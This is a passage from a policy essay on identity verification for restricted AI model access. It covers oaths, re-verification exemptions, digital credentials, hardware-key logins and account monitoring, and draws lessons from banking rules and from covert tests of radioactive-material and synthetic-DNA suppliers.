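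The experiments that have held up are about small temptations. *Do truth-telling oaths improve honesty in crowd-working?*, for example, measured dishonesty partly by how many online workers claimed to have flipped ten heads in a row, which happens by chance about once in a thousand tries. People who would lie about a coin for a little money may resemble petty fraudsters, but a designer can learn almost nothing from them about someone who has spent months planning an attack. The effect would also have to be far larger to matter there, because if an oath deterred one in ten people planning mass murder, the other nine would still sign.

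### What oaths are good for

An oath is most likely to deter people who haven't yet decided to do wrong, or don't realise that they are about to. Examples include a curious student and a hospital employee who assumes that working in IT gives them permission to scan everything. These users probably far outnumber attackers, and deterring them prevents real but modest harm.

The researchers behind the tax experiment, quoted in the BPS Research Digest, call oaths "low-key, cost-effective interventions", but accept that audits or punishment might work in some contexts. If a million users each spent a minute on the form, it would take them nearly 17,000 hours, worth about $500,000 at $30 an hour. The oath would be worth that time if it prevented more than a thousand frauds of $500 each, but not if it were given to spreadsheet users who pose no risk. Providers should therefore reserve it for requests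 where a false statement matters.

A signed lie can also give prosecutors a simpler case. If a member of the ransomware crew swears that the hospital employs him, and the hospital confirms that it doesn't, prosecutors could charge him with making a false statement before any attack, without proving that he planned one. False records can also support larger charges. In the $2.5 billion export case, they are evidence for charges of conspiracy involving smuggling, export violations and fraud.

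The gun cases suggest that the charge is easy to prove only if the form covers plain facts that the signer must know. State prosecutors struggled because buyers could plausibly say they didn't know the law prohibited them from having a gun. An AI user would find it much harder to claim not to know whether the hospital employed them or whether its head of IT had approved a scan. A declaration should cover facts like these and leave legal conclusions to the provider.

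An oath also puts users on notice, so someone who has signed a clear description of what they may do can't easily claim later that nobody told them. This helps prosecutors, and it also helps providers, who can close an account in minutes without going to court. A consultant who depends on the model may worry more about losing access than about a penalty that almost nobody receives.

All these benefits increase when the provider has verified the signer's name by other means. The user then knows that a false statement will lead back to them, and investigators know whom to question. A sworn statement is weakest when the provider relies on it to establish the signer's name.

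### When a sworn statement is enough

A provider can rely on a sworn statement alone if one liar could do only limited harm and the provider could stop them before the harm grew. Low-limit access to the second tier, which requires only a declaration, meets this test. A fraudster who lies to get it might send some phishing messages before the provider closes the account, but the victims can usually recover.

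Someone must also check at least some of the statements. Suppose a provider fully investigates one declaration in ten, chosen at random. A fraudster who opens ten accounts with false declarations has only a 35 per cent chance of avoiding investigation on all of them, while someone who needs only one account has a 90 per cent chance. Spot checks therefore work reasonably well against frauds that depend on many accounts, but very poorly against a single catastrophic request.

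Before relying on a statement about purpose, the provider should know who the signer is, and the signer should have something to lose. A hospital analyst with a verified name and a career to protect meets both conditions. If she swears that a scan has been approved, the provider could reasonably let her start with low-risk work, such as sorting known flaws by urgency, while it waits for the hospital to reply. A new company registered abroad, with no assets and unknown owners, meets neither condition, and the provider should confirm its claims before giving it any restricted access.

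In the fourth tier, a sworn statement can't replace a check, but a provider can ask a virologist to sign a statement after it has confirmed her identity, laboratory and project. Signing would remind her of the limits on her access and help prosecutors if she broke them. The provider should still decide whether to give her access as though she had not signed.

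## Exempting people who have already been verified

Many people who apply to use a restricted model have already proved their identity to the same provider, a bank or a government agency. An exemption can save a lot of work by letting them skip some or all of a new check. In Biometric Update's *Crypto pushes identity beyond KYC and into the transaction*, the verification company Sumsub says that one in three of its applicants has verified with it before. Users of the digital wallet MiniPay can now verify once with Sumsub and reuse the result with MiniPay's partner companies. The partners say this raised the share of users who complete verification from about 70 to 95 per cent, though both they and Sumsub have products to promote.

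Exemptions also spare honest people a second risk of being wrongly rejected. In the earlier example of a million applicants, a second document check with the same error rates would probably catch the two forgers who passed the first, if its errors were independent of the first check's. It would also reject about 29,000 more honest people.

Accepting an earlier identity check also reduces the number of copies of people's documents. Every company that photographs a passport creates another file that could be stolen. If it accepts an earlier check instead, it can store only the result and a note of who made the check, when and how.

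An exemption can be based on an earlier check by the provider, a check by another institution, or government vetting, which a user may be able to prove with a digital credential.

### The provider's own earlier check

In US banking law, the Code of Federal Regulations' *31 CFR 1020.100 Definitions* exempts existing account holders by excluding them from the definition of "customer", provided that the bank reasonably believes it knows their true identity. FinCEN's *Guidance on Customer Identification Regulations Financial Crimes Enforcement Network FAQs* treats every renewed loan as a new account, so without this exclusion a bank would have to identify the same borrower again at each renewal.

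The exclusion is narrow. Someone who repays a loan and comes back a year later for another must go through the check again if they have no other account at the bank. The exclusion also doesn't cover customers of the bank's sister company or new co-owners of an existing account.

FinCEN also explains how a bank can justify its belief that it knows the identity of people who were customers before the rule took effect in October 2003. The bank can show that it used comparable procedures when they joined, or that it has had a long and active relationship with them, with evidence such as repaid loans or tax information it sent to the authorities without any problem. FinCEN warns that such a history may not be enough for customers the bank considers high risk.

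An AI provider has less reason than a bank to treat a long relationship as proof of identity. The tax authority may notice if a bank reports a false taxpayer number, but an AI subscription can run for years on a prepaid card and a free email address without anyone checking the name on the account. An AI rule should therefore exempt existing users only from repeat checks of facts the provider has already verified. Suppose the hospital's analyst passes a document check in March to analyse malware, and asks in June to scan the hospital's network. The provider can skip rechecking her passport, but it still needs the hospital's permission for the scan.

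### Known customers and cash reports

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is sceptical of broad KYC rules for AI. It argues that US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 even when the client has been a "known customer" for several decades.

As Cato says, the reporting rule in the eCFR prohibits a bank from writing only "known customer" on the report. But the bank may rely on the signature card a customer signed when opening an account, if it examined identity documents before issuing the card and wrote the details on it. The customer then doesn't have to show the documents again, though the bank must still put those details in the report.

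In its broader claim, Cato overlooks the Treasury's exemption rules. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of a manual for US bank examiners, describes two groups of customers whose cash transactions banks do not have to report. The first is other banks, government bodies, companies listed on the main US stock exchanges, and subsidiaries in which those companies own at least 51 per cent. The second is ordinary US businesses that often handle large amounts of cash, including firms that withdraw it to pay their staff.

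An ordinary business can qualify for exemption once it has had an account for two months and has made five reportable transactions within a year. The bank can waive the two-month wait if it assesses the business and documents a reasonable belief that the business has a legitimate need for so much cash. Without the exemption, the bank would have to file 52 reports a year on a grocer who deposits $12,000 in cash every week.

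Private individuals can use this route only if they run a business as sole proprietors. Businesses that earn most of their revenue from certain activities, such as selling cars, practising law or medicine, or gambling, don't qualify. Cato's claim therefore holds for a retired depositor who has used the same branch for forty years, but not for many businesses.

These exemptions excuse a bank from filing a report but not from identifying the customer. An AI rule could still include their safeguards. The bank documents why the customer qualifies, reviews most exempt customers every year, and continues to report suspicious activity. If it follows the rules, it isn't liable for not filing the reports unless it has reason to believe the customer no longer qualifies. After two months without problems, an AI provider could stop asking a hospital to confirm each nightly scan, while still monitoring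 the scans and reviewing the arrangement once a year.

### Relying on another institution's check

A bank may also rely on another financial institution to carry out identification procedures for a customer they share. Under the eCFR, this is allowed on three conditions. The reliance must be reasonable in the circumstances. The other institution must be legally required to run an anti-money-laundering programme and be regulated by a federal regulator. It must also sign a contract agreeing to certify each year that it has implemented that programme and will carry out the agreed parts of the bank's procedures.

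If a car dealer checks a borrower's identity as a bank's agent, FinCEN holds the bank responsible for the dealer's mistakes. When a bank instead relies on another institution's check, responsibility can shift to that institution, which helps explain why the institution must be regulated. A bank can rely on a check that predates the identification rule if, for example, it reviews the other institution's procedures and finds them adequate. The bank must still meet the rule's other requirements, such as keeping records and notifying the customer.

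AI companies couldn't meet these conditions among themselves. No US regulator supervises their identity checks the way bank regulators supervise those done by banks, so an AI company that accepted another's check would have only the other company's word that it was sound. A contract could partly make up for this by requiring an annual outside audit and compensation for mistakes.

A bank would be a better source of verification because it already answers to a regulator, but lawmakers would have to write a new rule allowing AI companies to rely on its checks. The AI company would also have to ask whether the bank had finished its check, since banks can verify customers after opening their accounts.

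### Transport workers at chemical plants

A former US security programme for high-risk chemical plants accepted vetting that the government had already done for other purposes. Plants had to check the identity, criminal history, right to work and any terrorist ties of people with access to sensitive areas. They couldn't check for terrorist ties alone because only the government holds the terrorist watch list. The Department of Homeland Security's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Personnel Surety Program* (2015) gave plants four options for this check.

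| Option | What the plant did | Would it learn of a later problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct vetting | Sent the worker's details to the department | Normally yes, because the department kept checking the watch list |
| Reuse of earlier vetting | Sent the details of a credential the worker already held | Yes, because the department kept confirming the credential |
| Electronic reading | Read the worker's card with a machine | Only when the plant read the card against an updated list of cancelled cards |
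| Visual inspection | Looked at a federal credential | Often not, because a revoked card can look valid |

The second option covered several credentials, including the Transportation Worker Identification Credential (TWIC), a card for people who work unescorted in secure areas of US ports. The third option covered only the TWIC. The department considered the first two options the most secure and visual inspection the least secure.

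Electronic reading revealed less to the government, because the department never learned which plant a worker had entered. But this also meant it couldn't make sure the police knew about the plant if the worker was later linked to terrorism. Issuers of AI credentials face the same choice. An issuer that knows where people use their credentials can warn those services when it revokes a credential, but it also builds a record of which services each person uses.

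Plants that used the second or third option had to decide in advance what to do if they couldn't confirm a credential. The department also warned that a change in a credential's status should not count as evidence of terrorist ties. An AI provider should adopt both rules, since a credential may lapse simply because its holder forgot to renew it.

Congress let the chemical programme's legal authority lapse in July 2023, but more than 2 million people still hold a TWIC. According to GAO's *Transportation Worker Identification Credential* (2026), the card is generally valid for five years, and the government monitors holders almost in real time and cancels the card of anyone who becomes ineligible, for example after a murder conviction. But of the roughly 3,400 maritime facilities under the scheme, only cruise terminals currently have to use card readers, and other high-risk sites will have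 to from 2029. Where readers are not required, a guard who only looks at the card may miss a cancellation.

A Transportation Worker Identification Credential (TWIC) would give an AI provider useful but incomplete evidence. It shows that the holder has passed checks of terrorism, criminal and immigration records, but not that a dock worker who holds one has any reason to ask for restricted pathogen data.

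### Digital credentials that reveal one fact

Some digital credentials let the holder reveal one fact and keep the rest private, whereas a photo of a passport reveals everything on the page. These credentials include mobile driver's licences, which a growing number of US states issue, and the EU's digital identity wallets. A 2024 EU regulation requires every member state to offer a wallet by the end of 2026.

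Both commonly use the same method. The issuer, such as a motor vehicle agency, lists facts about the holder separately, for example the name, the date of birth and "over 18: yes". For each fact it picks a random number *r* and calculates a digest,

*d* = *H*(*r*, fact),

where *H* is a hash function, as in OpenAI's safety identifiers. The issuer then signs the list of digests and puts the signed list on the holder's phone, along with the facts and their random numbers.

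To prove their age, the user sends the signed list, the fact "over 18: yes" and the random number for that fact. The provider recalculates the digest, finds it in the list and verifies the issuer's signature. The other digests reveal nothing, because each was calculated with its own random number. Without those numbers, a provider could work out a user's date of birth by hashing each of the roughly 36,500 dates in a century and looking for a match. The phone also signs each exchange with a secret key stored on the device, so someone who intercepts the message can't reuse it.

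Two companies that receive the same signed list can tell that they share a user. An issuer can prevent this by giving each phone a batch of single-use lists with different random numbers. Another solution is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the phone prove mathematically that it holds a validly signed list containing "over 18: yes" without showing the list or the signature.

What a provider can learn depends on what the user reveals:

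| What the user reveals | What the provider learns | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Name, date of birth and photo | Who the holder is, according to the issuer | Their job, permission and purpose |
| "Over 18" only | The holder is an adult | Their name, and whether they have nine other accounts |
| Nationality only | One country of citizenship | Where they are, and whether they hold another citizenship |
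| A pseudonym made for this provider | The same wallet has been used before | Their name, and whether they have other pseudonyms |

As with any login, the provider also has to trust that the owner didn't unlock the phone for someone else.

Single-fact proofs work well when a rule depends on one fact. In June 2026, Anthropic could have kept serving Americans without collecting passports if enough of them had been able to prove their citizenship this way. Most mobile driver's licences would not have helped, because they don't establish citizenship.

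The same proofs are weak for tracing users. In the third tier of the example scheme, investigators may need to connect a ransomware attack to a person, and proof that a user is over 18 doesn't help them identify that person. The rule should therefore require a name in that tier, or a pseudonym that a trusted body can link to a name under a court order. A pseudonym could also help a provider keep out a banned user, but only if the system limits each person to one pseudonym per provider.

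EU law limits what providers can demand from wallet users. A service must register the data it plans to request and may not ask for more. It also may not refuse a pseudonym unless EU or national law requires it to identify the user. An AI company that asks for names because of its own policy, not a legal requirement, might therefore have to accept a pseudonym from a European wallet user, so lawmakers who want names must require them by law. Using a wallet is voluntary, so providers also need to offer another way to verify.

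### How exemptions fail

The earlier check may have been weaker than the new one. A quick check of a photo and a selfie may be enough for a small payment but not for malware analysis. Under FinCEN's advice, a bank may use a digital certificate as one way of verifying a customer, but the bank is responsible for ensuring that the company that issues the certificate uses the same level of authentication as the bank would. An AI provider that requires NIST's second assurance level should apply the same principle. It could accept a first-level check and ask only for what is missing, such as a second piece of evidence.

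An exemption can also fail because the earlier check verified something different. Companies often verify a business once and then treat everyone in it as verified, though approving a business doesn't prove who is using each login. OpenAI doesn't make this assumption for people with individual Daybreak Blue access. Those who belong to a Business workspace must still turn on the Advanced Account Security setting and register a hardware key. Organisations that want access for their staff go through a separate process.

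OpenAI's refusal is sensible, because membership of a workspace shows only that someone added the person to it. But the security setting is unavailable for accounts that a company manages through an Enterprise plan or whose email domain a company has claimed. Employees with these accounts can't meet the individual requirement and have to get access through their employer. Anyone who is denied an exemption should have some way to comply.

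Anthropic has changed its rules for businesses several times. It originally described its identity check only for individuals, but has since added a business check that asks for the organisation's legal name, address and registration number. The person applying on the business's behalf must also show a photo ID, so the company's registration doesn't exempt them from proving their own identity.

Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* lists changes that took effect on 8 July 2026, including a description of how the company handles verification data. The changes apply only to consumer accounts. Separate terms cover data from Team, Enterprise and developer accounts, which does not mean that Anthropic has exempted those accounts from verification, though business customers could read it that way.

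Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which the company revised in October 2026, is generous with exemptions in some ways but limits them in others. Approval doesn't carry over between a customer's accounts, so a hospital that uses both the Claude app and the developer console must apply twice. A hospital that reaches Claude through Amazon or Google must also link that account and apply to Anthropic, even though the cloud company already knows its customer. Repeating the whole business check for a second account proves little, so Anthropic could reuse its earlier check of the hospital's identity and review only what differs, such as the account's users and security settings.

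On small-business Team plans, however, approval for the programme's lowest level, Defense Access, applies to every user. If a hospital's three security analysts share a plan with a billing clerk, the clerk can also get help with malware analysis. On the larger plans, administrators can limit access by role or workspace, and Anthropic advises them to give it only to people who do security-related work.

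A security testing firm applying for Anthropic's next level up, Red Team Access, can use an accreditation such as CREST, an industry standard for testers, as evidence of competence. The firm must still verify its business and the person applying. Smaller firms without an accreditation can instead show, among other things, that they have been registered for at least a year and employ two certified testers.

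Information also goes out of date at different rates. A date of birth never changes and a name seldom does, but a job can end suddenly. If a fifth of a hospital's approved analysts leave each year and nobody updates the list, about 36 per cent of the original names will be wrong after two years. A single expiry date for the whole check would therefore mean rechecking names too often or jobs too rarely. Although an adult can't become a minor again, the 2025 version of the GUARD Act would have required companies to review users' ages periodically.

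Congress exempted plants in the chemical programme from having to submit a worker's details to the Department of Homeland Security more than once. This saved work, but the department warned that outdated names could make it miss real matches with the watch list or wrongly match innocent people. Plants could send corrections but didn't have to.

A provider can also raise its standards after approving someone. OpenAI gave existing individual Daybreak users until 1 October 2026 to meet its hardware key requirement. People who lose access because they turned off the required security setting must verify their identity again. Someone else could have taken over the account while its protection was weaker.

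### When the original check was faulty

In August 2026, some people with Daybreak Blue access found that OpenAI no longer treated them as verified. According to a notice in *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, this affected "a limited set of users", who would have to verify again.

Several users wrote that the new check didn't work. One said they had used Daybreak Blue for more than a month before losing it. They reapplied, as OpenAI's support staff suggested, and were found ineligible. Support then told them it could not restore the earlier result. Another user said that three attempts had failed and they could not start a fourth. Nobody has confirmed these accounts, and people whose new check succeeded had little reason to post.

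OpenAI has not explained the fault in detail, and the right remedy depends on what went wrong. If its system only lost the records of valid checks, OpenAI could have restored everyone's access. If the system approved people without checking them properly, OpenAI had good reason to check them again. OpenAI said it corrected its verification process and then removed access, which suggests the second explanation but doesn't confirm it.

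Either way, honest users lost access through no fault of their own. After a problem like this, a provider should let them continue low-risk work during the new check, and have a person review anyone who passed before and now fails. It should not count failed attempts against a user while the new check may be broken.

The damage would have spread if other companies had accepted OpenAI's approvals. Each company would have needed to know that the check was faulty and which of its users had relied on it. A shared check saves the most work when many services accept it, but a single fault then affects all of them.

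### Five tests for an exemption

A rule should apply five tests to each fact that an exemption would cover:

| Test | The exemption passes if | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Same question | The earlier check established the exact fact now required | Check the missing fact |
| Same strength | The earlier check would meet today's standard for the tier | Ask for the missing evidence |
| How recent | The fact is unlikely to have changed, or someone has confirmed it since | Confirm it again |
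| Who is liable | A named organisation has accepted responsibility for mistakes | The provider accepts responsibility or makes its own check |
| How revoked | The provider will learn promptly if the check is withdrawn or found faulty | Make a new check, or confirm the old one before each restricted session |

Suppose the hospital's analyst has Daybreak Blue access and applies to another AI company for third-tier work. OpenAI's approval could pass the first test for her name, but not for her permission to scan the hospital's network. The new company would need details of the check to judge its strength and age. If the company had no contract with OpenAI, the approval would fail the last two tests, because OpenAI wouldn't have to compensate the company for a mistake or warn it if OpenAI withdrew her access. The company should therefore check her identity itself.

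A mobile driver's licence would do better. The state's signature shows that the name on it is genuine, and the new company can ask for a recently issued copy. The state probably won't compensate the company for a mistake, so the company would bear that risk. If the state can't confirm that the licence is still valid, the company should ask for a fresh copy at each renewal. The company would still phone the hospital about the scan.

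In the fourth tier, an exemption should cover at most the identity check. A virologist who met an agent in person last year may not need to do so again, but the provider should confirm her job and her project each time she applies.

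## Running the scheme and testing it

An identity check shows who a user was when they applied, but the account may stay open for years and other people may end up using it. The provider has to make sure that only the verified person uses each account, notice misuse, withdraw access when necessary, and find out how many impostors its checks have let through.

### How a verified account changes hands

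Suppose the hospital's analyst has third-tier access. A thief could trick her into typing her password into a fake login page, or steal the session token that keeps her browser logged in. She could lend her login to a colleague who doesn't want to wait for approval, or sell it to the ransomware crew. A hospital programmer could also leave an API key, the secret string a program sends with each request, in code that outsiders can read. The provider usually treats anyone who has the key as the customer.

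A stolen account is easier to discover than a sold one, because the owner will report the theft once she notices it, while the seller and buyer both want to hide the sale. Lending an account is usually less harmful, but it makes the provider's logs unreliable. If three colleagues share a login, investigators can't tell which of them made a particular request.

A provider can make all of this harder by tying the account to something difficult to pass on, such as a physical security key or the user's face, checked with repeated selfies. It can also tie the account to the customer's own systems by using a list of approved network addresses.

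### OpenAI's hardware keys

OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to have a hardware key, a small device that holds a secret number. When the user logs in, the website sends a random challenge and the key signs it with the secret number. The signature also covers the website's address, so a signature collected by a fake login page won't work on the real site.

OpenAI accepts only hardware keys that are currently certified under FIDO2, an industry standard, and whose secret can't leave the device. During registration, the key must also send signed information about its model so that OpenAI can confirm the model is acceptable. Users can keep a passkey on a phone or in a password manager as their second login method, but it doesn't count as the hardware key.

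A login with the key proves that someone has the device the user registered, but not that this person is the user, who could sell the key along with the account. However, the user can't copy the key for a hundred buyers, as they could a password. To protect users after they log in, OpenAI also shortens sessions and emails users when someone logs in.

Automated use is harder to protect. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* explains that requiring the passkey for every API request would mean a person had to be present, and automated work could stop. If a person uses the passkey once and a program then runs on stored credentials, a thief can steal those credentials. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also requires the customer's network address to be on an approved list, which should make a leaked API key much less useful to an outsider. A rule should require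 something similar for all automated use in the top two tiers.

OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) announced the stronger login rules but gave organisations the easier option of attesting that their own login systems resist phishing. An attestation is only the customer's statement, so OpenAI or an auditor should test some of those systems.

Attackers may also try account recovery, which lets in people who have lost their usual way of logging in. On an ordinary account, OpenAI's support staff can verify such a user over a few days and then provide a one-time email login. Daybreak users don't have this option. They must turn on a setting that, according to OpenAI's help page *Advanced Account Security*, requires them to save recovery keys when they enrol. Each key works once, and the account unlocks 48 hours after the user enters it. Support staff can't reset the password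 or add a new login method.

The delay gives the real owner some time to notice a thief. It would also lock the hospital's analyst out for two days if she lost her login methods during an attack. If she had lost her recovery keys too, she might never get the account back. A hospital should therefore give each approved analyst a spare hardware key and have at least two people approved.

Users who don't meet the requirement lose the special access but keep standard access to ChatGPT, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports. Registering a key later doesn't restore approval automatically. Forrester adds that keys may be unavailable in some countries and difficult to use for people with limited dexterity or vision, so a provider needs to offer an alternative.

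OpenAI postponed its deadline for securing accounts as it made the requirement stricter. In April 2026, it set a deadline of 1 June and allowed passkeys stored in software. By July, it required a hardware key from 1 September. Yubico (2026), which makes such keys, announced on 1 September that the rule had taken effect for all members, but OpenAI's help page gives existing individual users until 1 October. The two dates are compatible if OpenAI applied the rule to new members first, though it hasn't said so. Existing individual users had four months longer than first planned to secure accounts that already had reduced refusals. A new scheme can avoid this gap by requiring the key before it grants access.

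### The 24,000 fraudulent accounts

Banning accounts one at a time can do little against a campaign that uses thousands of them. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The companies allegedly used the answers for distillation, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation is common and often legitimate, but Anthropic's terms forbid this use, and the company didn't offer Claude commercially in China.

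By Anthropic's count, MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. The companies used proxy services, which resell access to AI models. One such service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

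The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. Many individual requests also looked harmless. Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts, some of which shared payment methods, sent similar prompts or were active at coordinated times. It caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

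An identity check that allowed one account per person would have made the campaign more expensive. If the proxy services had paid 24,000 people $50 each to pass a check and hand over their accounts, they would have spent $1.2 million, or about 7.5 cents per exchange. That might deter a small reseller but probably not a large AI company. With only 1,000 verified people, the services would have needed about 16,000 exchanges from each account, and ordinary volume monitoring would have been more likely to catch them. A limit on accounts is therefore most useful when the provider also limits or reviews heavy use.

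Identity checks would not have revealed how the answers would be used. A proxy service could also have registered a real company and passed a business check. Some of the accounts were on other companies' cloud platforms, where a check on Anthropic's website would not have applied. A passport would not have shown whether a user worked for one of the three companies, since a Chinese citizen in Boston may have no connection with them and an American may be selling them access.

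Anthropic responded by tightening verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it said fraudsters exploited most often. Providers have good reasons to make access easy for students and small companies, but fraudsters will look for easy access too.

### Monitoring and withdrawing access

After approving a user, a provider can look for signs that the account has changed hands, such as a new device, unusual working hours, or requests that don't fit the declared project. For vetted security users, OpenAI also uses classifiers to look for suspicious cyber activity.

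Most alarms will be false if few accounts are used by someone other than their verified owner. For example, if 10 of 10,000 verified accounts have been stolen or sold, and monitoring flags 90 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the rest, it will flag nine accounts correctly and about 100 by mistake. The provider should therefore respond to an alarm by pausing restricted access and asking the user to log in with their hardware key and take a new selfie to compare with the one from the original check. This would catch a thief who has only the password, and usually a buyer who has the key as well. It would not catch the resentful hospital administrator, because he is the real owner of his account.

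If the person fails or doesn't respond, the provider can suspend the account until someone reviews the case. Closing it permanently should require evidence of misuse, because the analyst may be on holiday. For the fourth tier, the pause should come before the model answers the suspicious request.

Suspension also has to block every way into the account. If the provider blocks the analyst's login but leaves her API keys active, a thief's program will keep working. OpenAI says changes to a project's Daybreak access can take up to 15 minutes to take effect. A program that sends one request a second could send 900 in that time, so a provider needs an emergency control that works faster than its ordinary settings.

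After suspending a user, the provider should tell them which action or requirement led to the suspension and let them appeal to someone who didn't make the decision. When a hospital is under attack, the provider should decide the appeal quickly. If it restores access, it should remove the suspension from the user's record so that the next automated review doesn't count it against them.

A person banned by one provider may apply to another. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators of distillation with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. These could include network addresses and payment patterns, which help connect accounts without a shared list of names. Acting on a network address can also affect innocent people, because thousands of students may use one university's network.

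The DNA industry has considered more centralised systems. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes a 2004 proposal by the biologist George Church for a clearinghouse that would investigate suspicious orders and look for related ones at other suppliers. In 2020, commenters on the US government's guidance suggested official lists of approved customers and of restricted persons.

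AI companies could use a clearinghouse to share records of bans for serious misuse. For each ban, the clearinghouse should record the reason, the evidence and an expiry date, tell the banned person about the entry, and send any correction to every company that received it. Each company should treat a match as grounds for its own review. The clearinghouse should never list failed document checks, since nearly everyone who fails one is honest.

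### Sham companies and radioactive material

Providers cannot count the impostors they miss, but covert tests can help show how often their checks fail. Investigators apply under false pretences, with official permission, and record whether anyone stops them. This tests the staff who make the decisions as well as the document software, whereas a laboratory test covers only the software.

GAO has repeatedly tested controls on radioactive material that someone could use in a "dirty bomb", which spreads the material with conventional explosives. In 2007 its investigators set up a company that had only a postal box. They obtained a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) within a month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dirty-bomb material bought in GAO sting*. Nobody had checked whether the company was legitimate, and an official helped with the form, according to Senator Norm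 Coleman. The investigators then altered the licence and got agreements to buy enough material in total to be dangerous.

The NRC and the states that share its licensing work began visiting unknown applicants. In a second test, reported in 2016, GAO investigators leased empty premises for three invented companies and did not try to make the premises look like working businesses. GAO's *Nuclear Security* reports that the visits led officials to refuse two of the applications. In the third case, an official accepted the investigators' assurances and the company got its licence. White (2016), a health physicist at the NRC, writes that GAO then altered this licence and placed orders with two companies for what could have been double the authorised quantity.

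The NRC responded by training the officials who make the visits. But it still didn't require sellers to confirm a licence with the regulator for category 3 quantities like those involved here (category 1 is the most dangerous).

GAO exploited this in a third test. Its investigators forged licences for shell companies instead of applying for them, and bought category 3 quantities from two US suppliers. They then refused the deliveries so that the material went back safely. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) says that dispersing one such quantity could cause billions of dollars in economic and social costs. NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* adds that a third order failed because the licence was identified as fraudulent.

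The visits had made it harder to get a genuine licence, so the investigators used a route that did not involve a visit. An AI provider could make the same mistake if it vetted hospitals carefully but accepted a letter or certificate without contacting the hospital that supposedly issued it.

The US Government Accountability Office asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to immediately require sellers to verify licences for category 3 radioactive materials. In March 2024 the commission said it couldn't reach a decision on the draft rule, and two years later it had taken no further action. It also postponed its work on licences that are harder to forge, and now expects to finish that work in early 2027.

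### Test orders for influenza DNA

Like AI providers, suppliers of synthetic DNA have mostly customers who do harmless research, but a few orders could help someone make a dangerous virus. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* bought a short piece of the smallpox genome under an invented company name and had it sent to a house in London, as Epstein and colleagues recount.

A much larger test followed in 2023, when a team led by Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, placed orders with 38 suppliers for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people. Esvelt testified to the US Senate that 36 of them shipped DNA (*Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*, 2024). Together they sent enough to make the virus three times over. The buyer used a pseudonym, had no ties to influenza research,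 and claimed to work for an organisation that does no laboratory experiments. Only one supplier noticed a possible hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval, according to Quillette's *AI and the Bioweapon Threat* (2026).

About 95 per cent of the suppliers therefore failed. Even a simple legitimacy check should have raised doubts, because an organisation without a laboratory has no obvious use for the fragments. The suppliers had broken no law. Esvelt told the Senate that suppliers don't want to sell harmful DNA to unauthorised people, but nobody tells them which researchers and projects are legitimate. An AI provider that let "legitimate researchers" ask restricted biology questions would have the same problem, unless the rule also specified whose confirmation the provider should accept.

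The US government changed its policy several times afterwards. Epstein and colleagues explain that a September 2024 framework would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screened orders and checked that customers who wanted sequences of concern were legitimate. An order in 2025 reversed it. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, said in January that in recent tests several US companies were still willing to ship fragments of tightly regulated viruses to home addresses without asking questions.

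*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese news report based on coverage in *Science*, describes a policy the US government issued on 5 November 2026. Federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA from approved suppliers, which must verify customers and screen orders. The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days. Scientists quoted in the report welcomed the policy but pointed out that it doesn't cover privately funded buyers or DNA-making machines already in use. They also doubted whether NIST, which must run it, would get enough money.

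NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress should extend screening to customers the policy doesn't cover. A bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would do this and set up audits and adversarial testing of suppliers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. Several DNA companies endorse the bill, according to Cotton's office. This may be because suppliers that screen carefully would no longer lose orders to those that don't.

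### The weakest route

The radioactive-material tests suggest that a provider shouldn't judge its scheme by its best check. Suppose an AI provider offers three ways into its top tier. The document route stops 80 per cent of the attackers who try it, exemptions for people already verified stop 70 per cent, and sworn statements stop 10 per cent. If attackers know this and choose freely, they will all swear a statement, and the scheme will stop only 10 per cent of them. In general, with routes that stop shares *s*<sub>1</sub>, *s*<sub>2</sub> and so on, the scheme stops

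*s* = min(*s*<sub>1</sub>, *s*<sub>2</sub>, …, *s*<sub>*n*</sub>).

If the provider stops accepting sworn statements for the top tier, attackers will turn to the exemptions, and the share stopped will rise from 10 to 70 per cent. Improving the document check from 80 to 99 per cent would not have raised this share while the provider still accepted sworn statements.

Real attackers may not know which route is weakest, or may try several:

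| What attackers do | Share stopped with all three routes open | Share stopped without sworn statements |
|---|---|---|
| All choose the weakest route | 10% | 70% |
| Divide evenly among the open routes | 53% | 75% |
| Try each open route in turn until one works | About 6% | 56% |

The last row multiplies the chances of failing each route (for example, 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.056), which assumes the failures are independent. The row shows why staff who handle one route should be able to see failures on the others. An honest person may fail the document check and then need the fallback, so a failure should lead to closer review, not automatic refusal.

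Closing a route also excludes the honest people who depend on it, which is easier to justify in the fourth tier than in the third. A provider that keeps the fallback, with its witness and referee, in the third tier should test whether the fallback stops about as many impostors as the other routes do.

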